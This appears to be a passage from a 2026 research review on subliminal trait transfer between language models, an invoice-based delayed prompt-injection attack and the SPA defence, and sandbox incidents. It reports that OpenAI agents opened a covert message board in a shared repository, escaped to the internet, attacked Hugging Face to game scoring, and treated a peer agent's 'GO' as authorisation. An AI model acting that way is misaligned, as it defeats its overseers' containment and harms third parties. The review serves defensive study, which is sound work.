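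The student's steps overlapped 78% of the time with the direction that improves digit recognition, although the average overlap was tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still learned to match the three outputs. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism also operates over many steps, at least in a small network. Removing the overlap has limited use as a defence because the developer has to know which trait to remove. A published defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training reduced accuracy only to 49%.

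Transmission also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained an image classifier to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student copy only its outputs for handwritten digits. A narrow conventional network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate. Two convolutional networks, which are often used for images, picked up essentially none, because the part of the network that had changed barely affected how they read digits.

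In language models, much of what the student learns seems to be a single direction in its internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction in which an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations. When they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. In one model, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it prefer that animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

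### Replications and disputes

The effect replicates, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and extended it to politicians. In the clearest case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Ministral, another open model, showed almost no effect. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred a particular animal sometimes made the student name that animal less often. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight new tasks. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases with strict content filtering and found strong transmission for two of five traits.

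Researchers disagreed most about how the training method affects subliminal learning. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of additions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But that result depends on the settings and the amount of data, so training all the weights is not a reliable way to avoid the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The students named cats 3% of the time when all the weights were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA addition. With 500,000 sequences, both methods transferred the preference strongly.

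A developer can't show that a dataset is harmless by training one student on it and finding no effect. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving far from the original weights often strengthened the transfer, though one might expect them to reduce side effects.

Nief and colleagues also report a case in which a student trained under Qwen's standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 13% without them. The untrained model's rate was 9%. A test whose setup differs from the one used in training may therefore miss a trait.

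Later work also weakened the finding about a shared starting model, showing that some transfer occurs without one, though it is far weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their initial weights, their training data or the order of that data. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. Among Pythia models, 97% of students did when they started from the teacher's own model, typically by 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and data order both differed, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

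The difference shrinks when the student writes the training text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This worked partly because the probabilities include those for the word "bear" even if it never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer. Using different model families on either side of a boundary should therefore help most when one model trains only on the other's filtered text.

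### Skills and conditional behaviour

A fondness for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a one-line instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to what would worry a designer, using teachers and students derived from the same model.

One teacher model was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student model was trained on number sequences with no names and no French, yet it answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The student had picked up part of the teacher's rule for when to answer in French, and a test without women's names would not have revealed this.

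Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. In a third test, a student's score at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The best single direction Dubiński and colleagues found raised the score only to 48.8%, so the explanation from Blank and colleagues may not fully cover skills.

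Every student performed below its teacher, and some results needed special training choices. For example, a student learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on finished text learned the answer format but not the function. Dubiński and colleagues showed that complex traits can transfer but did not study how often this would happen in ordinary training.

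### An invoice that waits until Tuesday

Stored memory can also carry influence into later tasks, but conventional software can keep it separate from the model. Girrens and Wang built SPA around this possibility. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

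If the planner reads the stored invoice, the planted instruction can change Tuesday's plan, and even if the planner doesn't read it, the payment can still go to the attacker's account. The attack may succeed a day after the agent last contacted the outside source, so a defence that checks only new data will miss it.

SPA's planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step: load a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose a branch, or repeat. A checker follows the labels through the plan, including the labels of any data that determines whether a step runs. If a tool call would break the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not request another. This avoids the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, which happens through repeated attempts.

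After a successful request, SPA stores each result's value with its label and a description. The planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so an attacker who controls the invoice can't put instructions in it. On Tuesday, the planner sees a description such as "details of the Acme invoice" and writes a step to load the value. The value returns with Monday's label, so the account number is still untrusted. A payment tool that requires trusted input will reject it, but would also reject the genuine account number from the same invoice.

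AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't test memory. Girrens and Wang therefore split each of its 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. Each version below faced 949 attacks.

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Later planners see stored values, no flow control | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Later planners see only descriptions, no flow control | 62.5% | 0.3% |
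| Later planners see only descriptions, with flow control | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These rates correspond to six, three and two successful attacks. SPA had already rejected the plan in both of the last two, but AgentDojo still counted them as successes. The first row is more informative about the test, because that version let later planners read the stored text, yet only six attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests delayed attacks through memory. SPA's design is better evidence of its protection, because it keeps stored text away from the planner and restores the label whenever a plan uses the value.

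The planner could still use the memory when its contents were hidden. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the planner loaded it 89.9% of the time with flow control, compared with 95.4% without it. The policy caused most of the loss in utility by stopping about 45% of runs with flow control on. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, or marking one value as trusted after an explicit check. A user could then confirm the account number without making the rest of the invoice trusted.

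### Labels do not follow data into the weights

SPA can restore Monday's label because the invoice is still a separate item with its label attached. Training instead spreads each example's effect across the model's weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, notes that the weights do not link back to the training data by default. It also finds no general way to erase the effect of mistaken data from a trained model.

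Denning's rule would give the trained model the combined label of everything it learned from, and every reply would inherit that label. This can work for secrecy. For example, a company that trains a model on confidential mail could treat the whole model as confidential and use it only for people entitled to read all of that mail. The rule is much harder to apply to integrity, because language models generally learn from large amounts of text by strangers. A strict label would therefore make every reply untrusted, including every plan. FIDES avoids this by treating its models as trusted, an assumption about their training that can't be checked using its labels.

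Two papers from 2026 improve the records of what goes into training. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* presents FG-Trac, which keeps verifiable records of how training used each example. *Training Witnesses* offers formal guarantees about whether training used particular data, including evidence that it did not. A developer could use such evidence to show that the planner never trained on the quarantined model's summaries. But a record that training used an example doesn't show which later replies the example affected.

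*DebugLM* (2026) comes closer to putting labels in the weights by training a model to associate what it learns with tags for its sources. However, the model learns to produce these tags, while in SPA conventional software assigns the labels and the model can't change them. A learned tag could help a developer trace a fault, but it would be risky to rely on one to contain a model that might be wrong or hostile.

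No established method yet keeps labels enforceable after the labeled data has changed a model's weights. A developer can still enforce them before training by keeping the quarantined model's outputs out of the planner's training data. The developer would need to record which model wrote each example and what that model had read or trained on, because a list of numbers looks harmless no matter which model wrote it.

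## Incidents in which isolated agents reached each other or the outside

Components that can write to a shared store may pass material to each other through it long after their conversations have ended. In the summer of 2026, one such store connected more than a thousand OpenAI agents that were each supposed to be working alone. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR both published accounts on 26 August, and neither describes anyone intending to connect the agents.

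### What the sandboxes separated and what they shared

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, a closed-off computing environment with the usual programming tools. OpenAI (2026) had called the environment "highly isolated" in its first public account, in July. The environment's only network connection let agents install software packages from a repository that OpenAI hosted.

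The repository, a product called Artifactory, fetched packages from the internet and kept copies so that the agents never had to contact outside servers. It therefore needed its own internet connection. Agents in separate sandboxes all used the same repository, and many logged in with the same credential. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart or to stop them from communicating. An agent with only the permissions needed to install software could leave text in the repository for other agents to read.

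Agents were allowed to install packages, and the service that handled installation also served as a covert channel. OpenAI lists uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network activity as the risks its network controls were meant to address. The list doesn't include communication between agents, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to be isolated from one another. The designers seem to have assumed that separate containers would prevent such communication, and that agents would use a package service only to fetch packages.

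### Notes in May and a repair in July

The first exchange OpenAI describes began on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a database file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. According to OpenAI, they did this with the credential they had been given and without exploiting any vulnerability. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

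OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw some of this in late May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the improvised message board again, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use brought the repository down.

While restoring it, OpenAI's security staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about, limited the kinds of requests agents could make, and rebuilt the repository. The rebuild erased the notes as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or how much it mattered.

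Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had internet access and a new message board that didn't depend on the credential OpenAI had withdrawn.

The repair also left the models' training untouched, so erasing the board could not remove habits already stored in their weights. Most of the July activity came from an unreleased research model that had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI believes that the habit grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents work together through a tool they are given, and that training then reinforced it.

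### Twelve hundred agents on one board

METR traced the main July board to an agent that had an impossible task and posted a request for help late on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used this board, but every discovery one agent posted was available to all the others.

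About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same or similar models doing similar work. Unlike some signalling experiments, ExploitGym contained no instruction to communicate, although the models' training had rewarded collaboration.

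Most of the discussion on the board came from agents that were stuck. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the discussion. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored, in the hope of fooling the scorer.

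OpenAI had set limits for each agent separately, but these didn't cap what the agents could do as a group once they communicated. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then coordinated work among hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest.

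The board also let agents take orders from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The second agent had no authority to approve this, but no software in the system marked its message as untrusted. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but METR found that of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

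### How far METR could check

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

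The investigators checked how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimate that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, so the counts for the main board are fairly reliable.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and METR expects that others remain. It saw no sign that the agents were lying but isn't confident it would have caught them. It also couldn't run new experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

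METR's agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the planned remedies. The account of events in May therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR saw one transcript from before the July rebuild, in which an agent finds a message board already in use on 26 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

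### Connections that were open all along

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from transcripts that the first search had missed.

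One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, and Anthropic and its partner believed this too. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so no agent had to defeat a barrier. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't try to coordinate with other agents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a failure rate for sandboxes because the total doesn't separate runs in a sealed environment from runs with an open connection, or show how many agents tested a boundary that held. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no further case as severe.

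Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the closest thing to evidence of boundaries that held. Automated monitors checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and, in those run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. Models did use several misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox. METR (2026) similarly reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Both searches would give the same result for a boundary that no agent ever tested as for one that withstood a determined attempt.

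Agents can find one another through an ordinary public website without breaking out of their sandbox. The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 covers 122 runs in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material that it had left behind. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and AISI found that none had tried to break out.

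### Misconfiguration or capability

These events can be read as failures of ordinary security practice. Checking the connection before each test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. OpenAI gave supposedly separate agents a shared credential and a shared place to write, and let evaluations continue after warnings. Applying Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs would have identified the repository as a problem. OpenAI found that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

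Even the new message board in July fits this reading. Nobody had designed the repair to stop the agents communicating, so the board's appearance within two days of the evaluations restarting shows little about how they would have fared against a repair designed for that purpose.

The rival reading is that capable agents will find and use whatever they share, so precautions that used to be adequate no longer are. OpenAI's agents found several flaws that nobody knew about, so the company could not have patched them beforehand. The agents also regained internet access after a repair had restricted their requests to the repository. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July and a successful one early on 8 July. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

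Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's own documentation, that a model escaped from a restricted environment after researchers instructed it to try. This is a single case, but it provides some evidence about whether isolation works against a model that is deliberately trying to escape.

The number of agents matters as well as their skill. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of stumbling on some obscure flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is

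1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A security review that made 300 attempts with the same odds would find the flaw about 3% of the time. If the agents can also tell each other what they find, they can all use the flaw once one of them finds it. Agents in a large evaluation may therefore find an opening that a competent review would reasonably have missed.

The two readings are partly compatible, since a system can be badly configured and also face a harder test than its designers expected. They differ on whether an ordinary, well-run environment would have contained the agents. For Anthropic's incidents, it almost certainly would have. Anthropic's explanation in July was mainly operational, and in September it also blamed the models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, but it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The notes that OpenAI's agents left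 in May also suggest that ordinary isolation would have been enough, because the agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to leave them. The case for a higher standard rests mainly on OpenAI's agents reaching the internet by combining previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested and was relying on.

### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could test this directly by running an older and a newer model on the same tasks, with the same budgets and numbers of agents, in two environments. One would be a copy of the July environment, and the other would follow ordinary good practice, with no shared credential and no shared place to write. If neither model got out of the second environment, misconfiguration would be a sufficient explanation. If only the newer model did, ordinary good practice would have to become stricter. The tasks should include both solvable and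 impossible ones, because being stuck seems to be a major reason agents look for a way out.

Independent security reviewers could also list the environment's faults before any agent ran in it. If agents then used only the listed faults, that would support the misconfiguration reading, whereas regularly finding others would support the capability reading.

The companies' published comparisons mostly measure how willing models are to cross a boundary. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic built a simulated version of a misconfigured test, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Newer models are therefore not always more willing to cross a boundary, although Anthropic is cautious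 about how far results from a simulation apply to real systems. Neither company's result shows whether the boundary would hold if a model tried to cross it.

These incidents came to light because something went wrong. Nobody has published how many comparable environments contained their agents, for how long, or against how many serious attempts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures, nine days apart, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

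None of these environments tracked labels, so the incidents are not evidence against designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. Adding a label tracker to each of OpenAI's agents might not have been enough, because the repository would also have had to preserve the labels on whatever agents left there. Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't extended their guarantee to agents that share a message queue.

The incidents also don't indicate how often an office assistant would behave this way. The testers instructed models to attack computer systems and had switched off filters that normally block such work. That helps explain why the agents tried so hard, but the isolation should still have held. Companies run tests without those filters because they are relying on the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment really is contained.

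### How the boundaries changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. It is also moving high-risk code into virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and an independent one around the wider cluster. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk runs any path to the open internet, even through another service, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they still use. Most of these changes concern routes to the outside. Whether they also keep agents from reaching each other will depend on how thoroughly OpenAI separates the agents within the remaining services.

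OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This may make agents less likely to be persuaded by what they read on a future message board, but it would not rule it out. The agents had developed these habits during reinforcement learning, and in August OpenAI's largest planned run of that kind of training was still on hold.

AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives agents internet access. It says containment shouldn't rely on a model deciding to leave the boundary alone.

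Anthropic has asked outside testers of its unreleased models to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that each task can be solved. By default, its rules allow only one outside connection, the one to the model itself, which an agent needs to run. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no connection. Before an evaluation starts, the model under test should also try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. If testers published how many such attempts they made and how many succeeded, they would begin to supply the missing count.
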